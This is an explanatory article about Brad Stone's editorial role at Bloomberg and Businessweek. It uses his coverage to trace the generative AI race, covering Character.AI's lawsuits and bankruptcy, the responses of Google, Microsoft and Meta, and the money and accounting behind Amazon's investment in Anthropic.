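# Brad Stone's coverage of Big Tech's generative AI race, including Amazon's bets

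## Who is Brad Stone, and which AI coverage is his?

Brad Stone is an American journalist and author who has edited *Bloomberg Businessweek* since January 2024. His best-known books are two histories of Amazon, *The Everything Store* (2013) and *Amazon Unbound* (2021). Before taking over the magazine, he ran the technology desk at Bloomberg News. In those two jobs he oversaw a great deal of journalism about how Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon reacted to ChatGPT. He wrote little of it himself, so it is easy to credit him with other people's findings and arguments.

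OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT writes replies to questions and instructions that users type. It is an example of generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or code on request. It runs on a large language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. That skill, with some further training, lets the model write, answer questions and follow instructions.

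Training and running these models takes enormous computing power, which Amazon already rented out through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Cloud customers pay to use computing power and storage in another company's data centers instead of buying the machines. AWS brings in roughly $150 billion a year, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, and it is the main provider of training computers to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

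### Career

As a junior reporter at *Newsweek* in the 1990s, Stone was looking for a subject that would get his articles into a competitive magazine. He had used the internet in college, so he started writing about it. *Newsweek* then moved him to Silicon Valley just before the dot-com crash, he told the columnist Barry Ritholtz in Bloomberg Radio's *Brad Stone on Big Tech Companies (Podcast)* (2021). He went on to *The New York Times* and joined Bloomberg in 2010. Since then he has written more than two dozen *Businessweek* cover stories on companies including Apple, Google, Amazon and Tencent, according to Bloomberg Media's *Brad Stone*.

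Amazon was not an obvious subject for a book when Stone first covered it. In 2006 and 2007, eBay had a higher market value and Google seemed more interesting. Stone told Ritholtz that his first Amazon book, *The Everything Store*, was opportunistic, because there were already books about other big technology companies but not about Amazon. The book follows the company from its start in a garage through the dot-com bust and recovery, and won the Financial Times and Goldman Sachs prize for business book of the year.

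*Amazon Unbound* covers much more, including groceries, India, Prime Video, the private life of founder Jeff Bezos, and the origins of the voice assistant Alexa. Levinson (2021) called the book fascinating in a review for *The Washington Post*, which Bezos owns. Levinson noted that Amazon's stock market value rose from $141 billion to $1.6 trillion over the six years from late 2014.

Both books came out before ChatGPT, so Stone's authority on Amazon rests on his reporting about warehouses, Prime, AWS and the first Alexa. That reporting covered many large bets and prepared him well to judge how Amazon makes them, but it is much weaker evidence that he can tell which AI bets will succeed.

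### What a desk head decides, and what a magazine editor decides

Bloomberg put Stone in charge of its new global technology group in September 2015. Chris Roush's *Stone named head of Bloomberg’s global technology coverage* reprints the staff memo from John Micklethwait, Bloomberg's editor in chief. Stone would direct technology coverage on the terminal, the data and news service Bloomberg sells to financial firms, and help the editors who ran web, television and radio. Micklethwait wanted more stories from outside Silicon Valley, some hiring in Europe and Asia, and a new team on venture capital. A different group would continue to cover telecoms, media and entertainment.

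The head of a desk like this one decides which subjects get reporters, where those reporters sit and, through deputies, which stories they pursue. He does not do their reporting, and on a desk this size he can't have edited most of it line by line. The team had 65 reporters and editors in May 2021, when Stone gave an interview to the cloud-cost consultant Corey Quinn for Last Week in AWS's *Writing the Book(s) on Amazon with Brad Stone*. It had 80 by January 2024, according to Bloomberg Media's *Brad Stone Named Editor of Bloomberg Businessweek* (2024). AI was one of its beats, along with cybersecurity, startups and the large companies.

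The magazine job covers a narrower range of subjects, at least in technology, and gives him more say over each piece. Stone described it to Sarah Scire for Nieman Lab's *Bloomberg Businessweek’s editor believes print remains the ultimate “distraction-free news product”* (2024). He chose a plainer look than the magazine's older, flamboyant designs, and he thinks about which people deserve a cover. His rule for length is that a long story needs strong characters, surprises and a satisfying end, or it should be shorter. These decisions about selection and framing can change what a reader takes away even when the editor has not changed any facts.

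*Businessweek* has only a few dedicated writers (Stone counts himself as one) and draws most of its stories from Bloomberg's newsroom of about 2,900 journalists. For the first monthly issue, in the summer of 2024, Stone and Angelina Rascouet wrote the cover story on the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault. The same issue had a profile of the investor Jeff Yass by Annie Massa, a Wall Street reporter at Bloomberg News. Stone was the magazine's editor, but the findings in that profile are Massa's.

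The monthly schedule especially affects AI coverage. Stone told Scire that the magazine could no longer finish an issue on a Wednesday and have it with subscribers that Friday, so its stories have to stay relevant for longer. *Businessweek* also publishes online every day and aims for three long features a week. Still, readers who want to know which company released which model on which day are better served by the news desk. The magazine is more useful for profiles and long narratives, so its view of the AI race probably leans toward executives and their decisions.

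Before 2024, different people held the two jobs, and one story could fall under both. *Absolutely a Sprint* (Day, 2021) profiled Andy Jassy as he prepared to succeed Bezos as Amazon's chief executive. Matt Day was a technology reporter on Stone's desk at Bloomberg News, but the profile ran in *Businessweek*, which Joel Weber then edited. Jassy gave no interview, and Day built the piece from conversations with people around him. Credit or blame for what the profile says belongs first to Day.

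Stone has not run the technology desk since January 2024. Talking Biz News' *Bloomberg reorganizes leadership, bringing research and editorial closer* reports that a reorganization Micklethwait announced on November 16, 2026 put technology news under Caroline Gage, along with markets, global business and investigations. Stone's own memos are about the magazine. In April 2026 he announced that Chris Beam would join as a senior writer on finance (Roush, 2026, *Bloomberg Businessweek hires Beam as senior writer*). A 2025 Bloomberg News scoop about Amazon's AI plans is therefore part of Stone's coverage only if *Businessweek* ran it.

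Bloomberg Opinion is also separate. Its columnists argue their own views under their own names, and neither of Stone's jobs put him in charge of them. Dave Lee's opinion columns on Alexa are the most likely to be mistaken for Stone's coverage, because they deal with his old subject and carry the Bloomberg name.

### The main pieces

Signed work means anything with Stone's byline, whether a book, article, newsletter column or editor's letter. It is good evidence of what he thinks. Desk coverage means other journalists' work from the technology desk up to January 2024, or from *Businessweek* afterward. It shows, at most, what he thought was worth reporting or reading.

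- **October 2013:** *The Everything Store*. Stone is the author.
- **May 2021:** *Amazon Unbound*. Stone is the author.
- **2021:** "Absolutely a Sprint", the *Businessweek* profile of Jassy by Matt Day. Stone ran the technology desk.
- **June 2023:** a feature on the large companies' race to build generative AI. Stone ran the technology desk.
- **June 2025:** an editor's letter in *Businessweek*. Stone is the author, and edits the magazine.
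- **After January 2024:** a *Businessweek* story on Amazon under Jassy. Stone is the author, and edits the magazine.

Stone discussed the last of these on the Bloomberg podcast episode *A Stock Market of Amazonian Proportions*, where the hosts introduced Amazon as more of a utility than a retailer. He also wrote a column on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters. This list of his work is incomplete, since he contributed regularly to Bloomberg's technology newsletter, *Fully Charged*, for years.

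### How Stone reports on Amazon

Stone met with Bezos to pitch *The Everything Store* and brought a written proposal, because meetings at Amazon begin with everyone reading a document. Bezos read it in silence and said it was too early for a book about Amazon. He then let Stone talk to Bezos's parents, friends and some employees, but kept his own distance. Stone didn't meet with Bezos for *Amazon Unbound*. He told the company he was going ahead, and it made more than a dozen senior executives available.

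Stone told Ritholtz that both books were built on accounts from people who had worked on key projects, rather than on those interviews. Many of these people had since left the company. They were willing to talk, but carefully, because Amazon, like most large companies, tries to bind people with nondisclosure agreements. Hardly anyone inside can see the whole business, and Stone said the few who can are extremely disciplined in what they say. So he collected partial accounts until he had enough for a picture of the company to form.

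Official access can yield very little. While researching the second book, Stone interviewed Adam Selipsky, a former AWS executive who was then running the software company Tableau. Stone hoped Selipsky would be candid because he had left Amazon, but Selipsky stayed on script, and Stone thought the interview had not been a good use of his time. Selipsky later returned to Amazon as head of AWS, and Stone joked to Quinn that Selipsky had been smart not to burn any bridges.

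One worry about relying on former employees is that they may hold grudges and their knowledge goes out of date. Interviewing hundreds of people helps with grudges, since a false story is less likely to appear in many independent accounts, but it does less about outdated knowledge. The method suits a decision made five years ago, because some of the people involved have since left, but I expect it to work less well on an AI project that is still under way.

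Stone's best check on biased sources came in his reporting on Amazon's marketplace, where outside merchants sell through Amazon's site. Many merchants complain about the company, and he wanted to know whether the complaints were typical. So he went to every seller Bezos had mentioned in the previous decade's shareholder letters, rather than to known critics. He told Quinn that almost all of them had become disgruntled over rising fees, changing rules and the difficulty of reaching a person at Amazon. The sample was small and not random, but its bias favored Amazon, because these sellers were the company's own success stories.

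Amazon's leaders disliked the first book. Stone sent Bezos a copy and told Jay Greene of *The Seattle Times* that he had heard nothing back. MacKenzie, Bezos's wife at the time, and Jassy, who then ran AWS, each left a one-star review on Amazon's site. Stone, himself a party to the dispute, told Quinn he had since come to understand that Bezos organized the review campaign, partly because he objected to the book's treatment of his family life, and that some executives declined to join in. Stone did not recall Jassy naming many specific errors, and said there were no hard feelings when the two met later.

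The book's reputation also helped Stone report *Amazon Unbound*. People he contacted already knew who he was, and some trusted him because they thought he had got Amazon's early years right.

Stone told Quinn that he admired what Amazon had built, and that he was a Prime member with several Alexa devices at home. He thought some popular criticisms of the company were plainly wrong, such as the claim that shoppers are locked in, because they can easily open a rival store in another browser window. His own criticism was that Amazon moved too fast. It opened its marketplace to sellers around the world with few safeguards, and counterfeits and fraud followed. It quickly built a delivery network out of contractors with minimal guidance, and people died in accidents. Stone saw Amazon as a company that watches its competitors closely and hurries to get ahead of them, despite its talk of caring only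 about customers.

Amazon's finances are the hardest part of the company to report on. Stone called the company "deliberately opaque" in his conversation with Ritholtz, and his main example was AWS. For years Amazon did not publish the division's results because, Stone says, Bezos did not want competitors to learn how good the business was. Heavy spending on warehouses, data centers and expansion abroad hid the profits further. Some critics accused Amazon of using AWS to subsidize its other businesses. Stone told Quinn in 2021 that this criticism was unfair because, as he read the accounts, most of the profits from AWS were going into more data centers.

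## How did the coverage describe the race and its dangers?

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, Stone wrote his column about Character.AI, a startup that let users build their own chatbots. Many of the bots imitated famous people, which Stone argued invited legal battles. Legal battles followed, but the most damaging ones were about harm to teenagers and had little to do with celebrities.

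### Character.AI's legal trouble

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021 after leaving Google, which had reportedly quashed their attempts to develop a chatbot, according to Tubefilter. In The Spokesman-Review's October 2022 story *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*, Shazeer said presenting the bots as characters insulated users from some risks. Each chat carried a warning line, and an "AI" button was there to remind people that everything was made up. De Freitas compared this to the disclaimer on a film based on real events, where the audience expects some departure from the truth.

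Stone saw the impersonations as a legal risk, but an investor found them charming. In *Investing in Character.AI*, Sarah Wang (2023) of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz described a birthday dinner at which the guests asked a fake Elon Musk about Mars and a fake Queen about Prince Harry's departure. The firm published this in the same month as Stone's column.

Rachel Metz, a reporter on Stone's desk, returned to the subject that July in *One of the weirdest AI unicorns worth $1 billion* (Metz, 2023). Metz found that the site's imitation of Albert Einstein had answered 1.6 million messages. In the Taipei Times (2023) version, Metz also counted 20 different imitations of Mickey Mouse and asked who owns an imitation personality.

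Axios' *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025) reported that Disney sent the letter in September 2025 to protect its characters. Axios took it as a sign that Disney expects AI platforms to find and remove copyrighted characters themselves, a duty that AI companies have tried to avoid. Character.AI seemed willing to comply. The dispute is the closest match to Stone's prediction, but it concerns copyright, which protects invented characters. A celebrity who objects to a chatbot would more likely rely on the right, recognized in many US states, to control commercial use of one's name and likeness.

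Among the chatbots that imitated real people, those of dead teenagers caused the most distress. Nolan (2025) reported in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* that Megan Garcia was already suing Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, when she learned that the site was hosting chatbots based on him. The Fortune article also noted that the BBC had found bots of two British girls: Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14, and Brianna Ghey, whom two teenagers murdered.

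More families filed three complaints in federal courts within two days in September 2025, accusing Character.AI and Google of psychologically abusing teenagers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). The next month, Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its bots. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) linked the change to the lawsuits and to pressure from lawmakers. The founders' defense in 2022 had assumed that users knew they were being entertained, but the families argued that some teenagers had become much more deeply involved.

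By then the founders were long gone. They left for Google in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025). Dominic Perella, the company's top lawyer, became interim chief executive and within days was facing questions from about 100 employees at a staff retreat in Napa. (These 2025 Bloomberg stories are not part of Stone's coverage.)

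Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It had settled several of the lawsuits earlier that year. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Because the filing lists costs first, it only partly supports the idea that lawsuits caused the bankruptcy, though a company in bankruptcy has its own reasons for choosing its words.

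Disney, which Dent (2026) called a former foe in *Character.AI just filed for bankruptcy*, then bid $20 million for a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. A new entity called Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million for the chatbot service, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, about 20 times the two bids combined.

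The court still has to approve both sales, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that forty-two state attorneys general moved to block the sale of users' data. The attorneys general say 2.1 million of the American accounts belong to minors. The company says it will not transfer any accounts of users under 18.

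Stone's column was therefore right to warn that the product would lead to lawsuits, but mostly wrong about who would file them.

### The boom and the 2017 paper behind it

Three months after the column, *Businessweek* built its annual technology issue around AI. The lead feature appeared online on June 15, 2023. Bloomberg Law's *AI Has Silicon Valley on Another Manic Quest to Change the World* (2023) has no byline, so its judgments are best credited to the magazine.

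The Bloomberg Businessweek (2023) feature opens at a social club in San Francisco's Ferry Building, where 300 founders, investors and journalists had met to discuss generative AI. It compares the mood to a religious revival. The host, the futurist Peter Leyden, told the crowd that San Francisco was about to see a burst of reinvention. (Leyden's *The Real Implications of Generative AI* puts the invited crowd at 250.) Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the magazine that AI had made the city the center of the industry again. Altman and Leyden both had a stake in the boom, and the magazine did not fully endorse the optimism at the event.

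*Businessweek* traced the boom to "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper by Shazeer and seven other Google researchers. The paper introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other large language models.

Earlier language systems typically read a passage one word at a time and kept a running summary of what they had read. The summary lost detail over long passages. Training was also slow, because each step could start only after the previous one finished.

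A transformer compares the words in a sentence with each other directly. In "The bank raised its fees because it was losing money", a reader knows that "it" means the bank. A transformer gives every word three lists of numbers, which the paper calls a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query for "it" by the key for each of the other words to score how relevant that word is. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to blend the words' values into a new representation of "it". If training has gone well, "bank" gets a large weight and "fees" a small one. The network does this for all the words at once and repeats the process through many layers. It adjusts its numbers during training until its predictions improve, without anyone programming in the rules of grammar.

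*Businessweek* explained how transformers weigh words but left out their gain in speed, which mattered at least as much to the business. Because they process a whole passage at once during training, developers can spread the work across thousands of chips and train on far more text.

Google published the idea, which is partly why it was not the first to profit from it. OpenAI researchers took notes when the Google team presented the paper in December 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model the next summer. The note-taking is a vivid detail, but anyone could read the paper.

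OpenAI was able to compete because the idea had been published, but that doesn't explain why Google, with the same idea and more money, was slower to release a chatbot. Google already had one called Meena, which De Freitas had created and Google later renamed LaMDA. The most likely reason for the delay is that Google had more to lose than a startup, which had no established search business to protect. A chatbot that answers questions directly could draw people away from the search pages where Google sells advertising, and one that makes things up could damage its reputation for reliable facts.

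Some of the people who knew the technology best left Google, including Shazeer. "We taught OpenAI most of what they know," he told *Businessweek* at Character.AI's Palo Alto office. Google paid a very high price to bring him back through a licensing deal in 2024.

*Businessweek* called the excitement over AI a frenzy not seen since the dot-com years. JPMorgan Chase estimated that enthusiasm for AI accounted for 45% of the S&P 500's gains in the first four months of 2023. The magazine also covered skeptics fairly, including their concerns about inaccurate answers, bias and money. Mar Hicks, a historian of technology, said a boom would definitely lead to a bust. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, complained of "AI tourists" selling products that did not exist.

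The comparison with the dot-com years fits startups better than the giants, as the New York Times article *Why the AI boom Is unlike the dot-com boom* pointed out. The earlier crash wiped out more than $5 trillion in stock market value and helped push the US into recession. This time much of the money comes from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta, which can survive large losses. The startup Character.AI went from a billion-dollar valuation to bankruptcy in under four years, much like a dot-com company, but Google had hired its founders long before it went bankrupt.

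Stone had written about this kind of outcome a year before the feature, in *The Tech Issue* (Stone and Chapman, 2022). That article, which Stone signed, unlike the 2023 feature, divided Silicon Valley's work into wealth creation, described as invention and patient business building, and moneymaking, the hunt for a quick buck. Character.AI does not fit neatly into either category, because its founders had helped invent the technology but then left the company as part of a deal with Google.

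### How Google, Microsoft and Meta responded

By March 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, was rushing to catch up in a field that Google had considered its own, according to *Google's ChatGPT Response?* (Brustein, 2023). The rest of the headline, "Stuff AI Into Everything", sums up the strategy. Brustein relied on current and former employees, many of whom asked for anonymity. One described a mix of "abnormally high expectations and great insecurity" around every AI project. ChatGPT looked even more threatening because OpenAI was so close to Microsoft, Google's old rival in search.

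Adding AI to existing products is a sensible plan for a company with Google's reach, since it already has the users. It can also be a way to look busy, which seems to have worried the anonymous employee in Brustein's reporting. The plan did not keep Google behind for good, and by late 2026 the strongest public models came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Keeping people has been harder. In the June 2023 feature, the investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, predicted that merging Google's two AI divisions would cause researchers to leave and that the best would start companies. Khosla had a financial interest in that outcome because he invests in such companies. Three years later, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for Google DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that this and other departures had raised doubts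 about Google's ability to stay at the forefront. Jumper's move matched Khosla's prediction that researchers would leave, but he joined an established rival instead of founding a startup.

Microsoft had the best start of the three. It invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, which gave it an early position in the technology without having to invent ChatGPT itself. That June, "How Microsoft Took the Lead" in Bloomberg Businessweek said Microsoft, OpenAI's largest shareholder, was "poised to reap billions".

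Two years later Stone was editing the magazine, and its feature on Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was less positive. Microsoft was then the world's most valuable company, but *Businessweek* reported that nervous customers and a "volatile partnership with OpenAI" were complicating matters for Nadella. Both accounts can be true, since an investor can make a great deal of money from a partner and still be uncomfortable depending on it. In late 2026, none of the leading public models was Microsoft's own, so the company still needed other developers for the best technology.

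Meta's most visible early response was a set of chatbots with celebrities' faces. *Fortune* and *VentureBeat* covered them in 2023, in articles Stone did not write. One character, named Billie, had Kendall Jenner's face. *Fortune* (2023) reported that Meta compared the celebrities to actors playing roles. If the celebrities had agreed to their roles, as that comparison implies, Meta had avoided the problem Stone described in his column.

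Meta's celebrity chatbots could confuse children. Elizabeth Adams, a child psychiatrist, asked her nine-year-old daughter why the chatbot with Kendall Jenner's likeness was called Billie. The girl guessed that Jenner was hiding because she was famous. Adams took this as confirmation that children can't tell real from fake with this technology. One child's answer proves little, but lawsuits against Character.AI later drew wide attention to the same problem.

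Character.AI responded to Meta's launch by posting "That looks familiar" on X, and Shazeer took the imitation as a compliment, VentureBeat reported. Amazon, also interested in characters, announced a Character.AI feature for Alexa. Meta has kept releasing models, but by late 2026 they trailed the best from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Stone's letter about the speed of AI

The June 2025 issue of *Businessweek* also focused on technology. The cover story was about DeepSeek, a Chinese startup whose R1 model had impressed analysts because the company had raised far less money than its American rivals. Other articles covered the first of OpenAI's Stargate data centers, in Texas, and a Harvard project that uses AI to look for signs of alien life. Stone's introductory letter also mentioned Anthropic, which the magazine profiled, and Apple's troubles. It did not mention Google, Meta, or Amazon,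 the company Stone knows best.

Stone argues in the letter that people could see the advance at once when ChatGPT came out, because everyone uses language and could judge the answers. He says AI has improved immensely since then, but many people are "too unsophisticated to notice".

He turned to Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for an explanation. Tegmark argues that people cannot recognize progress in subjects they don't know well. Most people are not advanced mathematicians, so they may have missed that AI went from high-school algebra to difficult calculus within a few years. Few are skilled enough musicians to appreciate that it had learned to read sheet music and compose in the major genres.

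The argument is strongest for mathematics. By late 2026 AI systems were solving research problems that had been open for decades, with proofs that very few people can follow. It is weaker for everyday work. A programmer can tell whether this year's model fixes more bugs than last year's. In an article in the same issue of *Businessweek*, workers from different industries had noticed AI's progress and described how they were adapting to it.

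Tegmark gives a good reason to distrust casual impressions of AI, but people without expertise can overestimate AI as well as underestimate it. Someone who can't judge a calculus answer won't notice when it's wrong, especially if it's written confidently. Stone cited no survey comparing what people think AI can do with what it does, which would help settle the matter.

Stone also introduced Tegmark only as a physics professor. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Stone should have told readers that the only expert in his piece was a campaigner on the subject, though that doesn't make Tegmark wrong.

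Tegmark also offered reassurance. He expects the human instinct for self-preservation to prevail, because business leaders and politicians who favor AI don't want a system that could overthrow the government, just as they don't want plutonium to be legal. Stone called the overall picture "a bit unsettling" but didn't make his own forecast, give odds of a disaster, or propose a policy. He emphasized AI's potential to shift power between countries and companies and to change how people live and work.

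The reassurance is hard to reconcile with the warning. If most people can't see how fast AI is improving, most politicians probably can't either, and they may react too late. Leaders can also keep working toward a system they fear because they fear a rival's version more. Stone's letter describes that kind of pressure, with American companies determined to keep the West ahead of China. Plutonium is also easier to control than AI because it is scarce and hard to make, while anyone who obtains an AI model's files can copy them.

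Character.AI is a small example of a company acting out of self-preservation. Its founders were discussing the risks to users in 2022, but the company did not ban open-ended chats for minors until three years later, after a 14-year-old had died and several families had sued. The company could still change its chatbot service at that point, but there might be no chance to fix a system capable of overthrowing a government after it had caused harm.

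## Why did Amazon put billions into Anthropic and data centers?

Amazon invested in Anthropic because AWS needed a leading AI model to sell and a large customer for Amazon's own chips. It then spent far more on data centers, because Anthropic and other customers wanted more computing power than AWS could supply. In 2023, though, reporters on Stone's desk mostly described Amazon as trying to catch up with Microsoft and Google.

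### The 2023 coverage and Amazon's replies

In April 2023, Amazon announced Bedrock, an AWS service that lets customers use AI models made by Amazon and other companies. A bank, for example, could use it to build a chatbot without training its own model. In May, Matt Day reported that customers could not yet test the service and that Amazon had offered only one testimonial. Companies often announce software early, but Day's report suggests that Amazon was in a hurry to be seen doing something. Two years earlier, Stone had similarly criticized Amazon for moving too fast in its marketplace and delivery businesses.

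Amazon's executives replied that it was too early to tell which companies would lose. Adam Selipsky, then head of AWS, said companies were only "three steps" into a 10-kilometer race, as Pringle (2023) reported in *Amazon isn’t launching a Google-style ‘Code Red’ to catch up*. Matt Wood, an Amazon vice president, described it as three steps into a marathon. In July, Andy Jassy said many of the new chatbots were part of a "hype cycle", while Amazon was working on the "substance cycle".

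Jassy's slogan can't be tested, but he also described a plan, which Confino (2023) reported in *Andy Jassy dismisses Microsoft and Google A.I. ‘hype cycle’*. Jassy divided generative AI into three layers: chips, models and the applications people use. He expected almost all the applications to be built on six to eight models. Because building a model costs billions of dollars, most companies would rent one and adapt it with their own data. Amazon would supply both the model and the computing power.

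Alex Kantrowitz took this plan seriously in TheWrap's *Inside Amazon’s Low-Key Plan to Dominate AI*. He thought Amazon wanted a share of every AI product more than a hit of its own. Wood explained that a company might train a model once a week or once a month, but its customers could query it tens of thousands of times a day, and Amazon would charge for the computing each time. One of the column's examples was Bloomberg, Stone's employer, which had used AWS to build a language model for finance. Bloomberg was therefore an AI customer of the company Stone's desk was covering, though the desk's articles that year were unflattering to AWS.

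Kantrowitz also thought Amazon could present itself as neutral, partly because it had no multibillion-dollar tie to an AI developer. That changed in September, when Amazon agreed to invest in Anthropic. Ludlow, Day and Bass (2023), in *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in ChatGPT rival Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic would move most of its software to AWS and train future models on Amazon's chips. They explained that many people saw AWS as a laggard because it had neither a hit product nor a famous exclusive partner, while OpenAI ran on Microsoft's data centers. AWS usually built its own products and made fairly small acquisitions. An investment close to $4 billion would be its largest known deal, which suggests that Amazon's executives were more worried than they implied when they talked about long races.

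Bloomberg's December article, excerpted at length in Slashdot's *Amazon's Cloud Business Looks Vulnerable in Wake of ChatGPT*, described a "humbled AWS" at the company's annual trade show in Las Vegas. Startups were building on AI services from Microsoft and Google, and analysts at Sanford C. Bernstein joked about Amazon's many announcements, "This is what last place looks like." The article was less harsh than the headline. It said AWS would be fine in the short term because its servers were still the default choice for most companies, which were still only experimenting with generative AI.

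The market figures supported that caveat. AWS had held 31% to 33% of the cloud market for a decade, against 23% for Microsoft and 10% for Google, according to *Amazon's big bet on Anthropic looks even more important* (Colvin and Robison, 2023). But both rivals were gaining.

### How the Anthropic deal works

Amazon gives Anthropic cash. Until 2026 it did this through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at an agreed price. Anthropic needs huge amounts of computing power and buys much of it from AWS, so some money returns to Amazon as cloud revenue.

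Anthropic does part of its training on Trainium, Amazon's own chip for training and running AI models. Most developers rely on Nvidia's chips, which are expensive and often scarce. If Amazon's chips do the same work for less, AWS can lower its prices or make more profit. Brad Shimmin, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, gave Colvin and Robison a hypothetical example in which AWS would win by offering Claude at a third of the cost of running OpenAI's models.

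A new chip also needs a demanding user, because ordinary customers rarely push it hard enough to expose its weaknesses. Amazon said in April 2026 that Anthropic's engineers talk with its chip designers almost daily, and that what they learn from training Claude influences the next generation of Trainium. The two companies also built Project Rainier, a group of data centers with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. Both have reasons to praise the partnership, but Anthropic would have had no use for so many chips if they could not train a leading model. Still, Anthropic has committed more money to Google's cloud than to Amazon's.

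AWS then sells Claude to its own customers through Bedrock and keeps a fee. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44% between January and September 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Amazon is therefore Anthropic's investor, supplier and distributor, and its Nova models compete with Claude. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies can see its pricing and might favor their own needs when computing power is short. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals as head of the Federal Trade Commission, said they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

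### What Amazon paid, and what it has gained

Amazon paid Anthropic a first instalment of $1.25 billion in September 2023. It added $2.75 billion in March 2024, completing the original $4 billion, Fortune (2024) reported. Later that year it promised another $4 billion, for a total of $8 billion, and paid the new sum in stages, including $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to Game Industry Library (2025).

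In April 2026 Amazon said it would invest another $5 billion in Anthropic, plus up to $20 billion if Anthropic met certain commercial milestones. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026), citing a company filing, reported that Amazon bought $10 billion of the stock that quarter. Amazon has now invested about $18 billion in total. If all $10 billion counts toward the April agreement, Amazon could still have to invest up to $15 billion more.

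The early investments bought shares very cheaply. The notes from 2023 and 2024 convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 on November 19, 2026. At that price, each dollar in the notes converting at $2.09 was worth almost $40, and each dollar in those converting at $5.05 was worth about $16.

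When Anthropic went public, Amazon held 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of the company, worth about $161 billion. Lichtenberg calculated that converting the rest of Amazon's notes would add about $128 billion. The total, $289 billion, is 16 times what Amazon invested. Amazon can't spend any of this until it sells, and selling a large part of the stake quickly would probably push the price down.

The gains still appear in Amazon's profits, in a way that can mislead. Accounting rules keep most changes in a note's value out of net income until Amazon converts the note into stock, when it records the accumulated gain as income. If Anthropic later sells stock to other investors at a higher price, Amazon marks up its Anthropic stock to match. In 2025 Amazon recorded gains of $5.6 billion from conversions and $7.7 billion from markups, mostly on Anthropic, according to its annual report (2026).

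Amazon's gains on Anthropic were much larger in 2026. Its first-quarter results (2026) included $16.8 billion of these gains before tax, and its second-quarter results included $53.4 billion of other income, mainly from the same source. Amazon's net income in the second quarter was $62.6 billion, so most of its profit probably did not come from selling goods or cloud services. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) rightly advised investors to treat that quarter's unusually large profit with care.

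In the third quarter, by contrast, net income alone made the business look as if it was getting worse. Operating income, which excludes these investment gains, rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion, but net income fell slightly because Amazon had recorded a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic a year earlier.

### Is the demand real?

Critics call these arrangements circular. A cloud company invests in a startup, the startup spends the money on the investor's cloud, and the investor reports the spending as growth. That growth helps justify a higher valuation for the startup, which gives the investor a paper profit, and none of this requires demand from anyone outside the arrangement. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made an early version of the complaint to Colvin and Robison in 2023: "It's the same rich people making each other even richer."

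The best reply is that Anthropic now has a great deal of revenue from outside the circle. It took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from businesses that pay by usage, as Sebastian Herrera and Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow in the first half was positive. If most of its investors' money was still in the bank, Anthropic can't have been paying its cloud bills mainly with Amazon's money.

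Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, about six times what Amazon has invested in Anthropic. Even if Anthropic spent all of Amazon's cash on AWS, customers or other investors would have to cover the rest. The complaint that Amazon's investment just comes back as AWS revenue was fairer in 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic had far less revenue of its own.

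A weaker version of the objection still holds, because Amazon is building for ten years of demand that is real today but may not last. Anthropic owes AWS the $110 billion whether or not it uses the computing power, but many of its own customers can cut their spending with little or no notice. Anthropic's cloud commitments to all suppliers total at least $475 billion. Some customers have already begun to question what they are getting. Axios' *Anthropic's make-or-break moment* (June 2026) cited a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 40% of companies reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%.

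### Safety and competition at Anthropic

*Businessweek* profiled Anthropic in 2025, when Stone was editing the magazine, and focused on the tension between the company's concern for safety and its need to compete. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they disliked its partnership with Microsoft and feared it was becoming too commercial, but two years after founding Anthropic, they took money from Amazon and Google.

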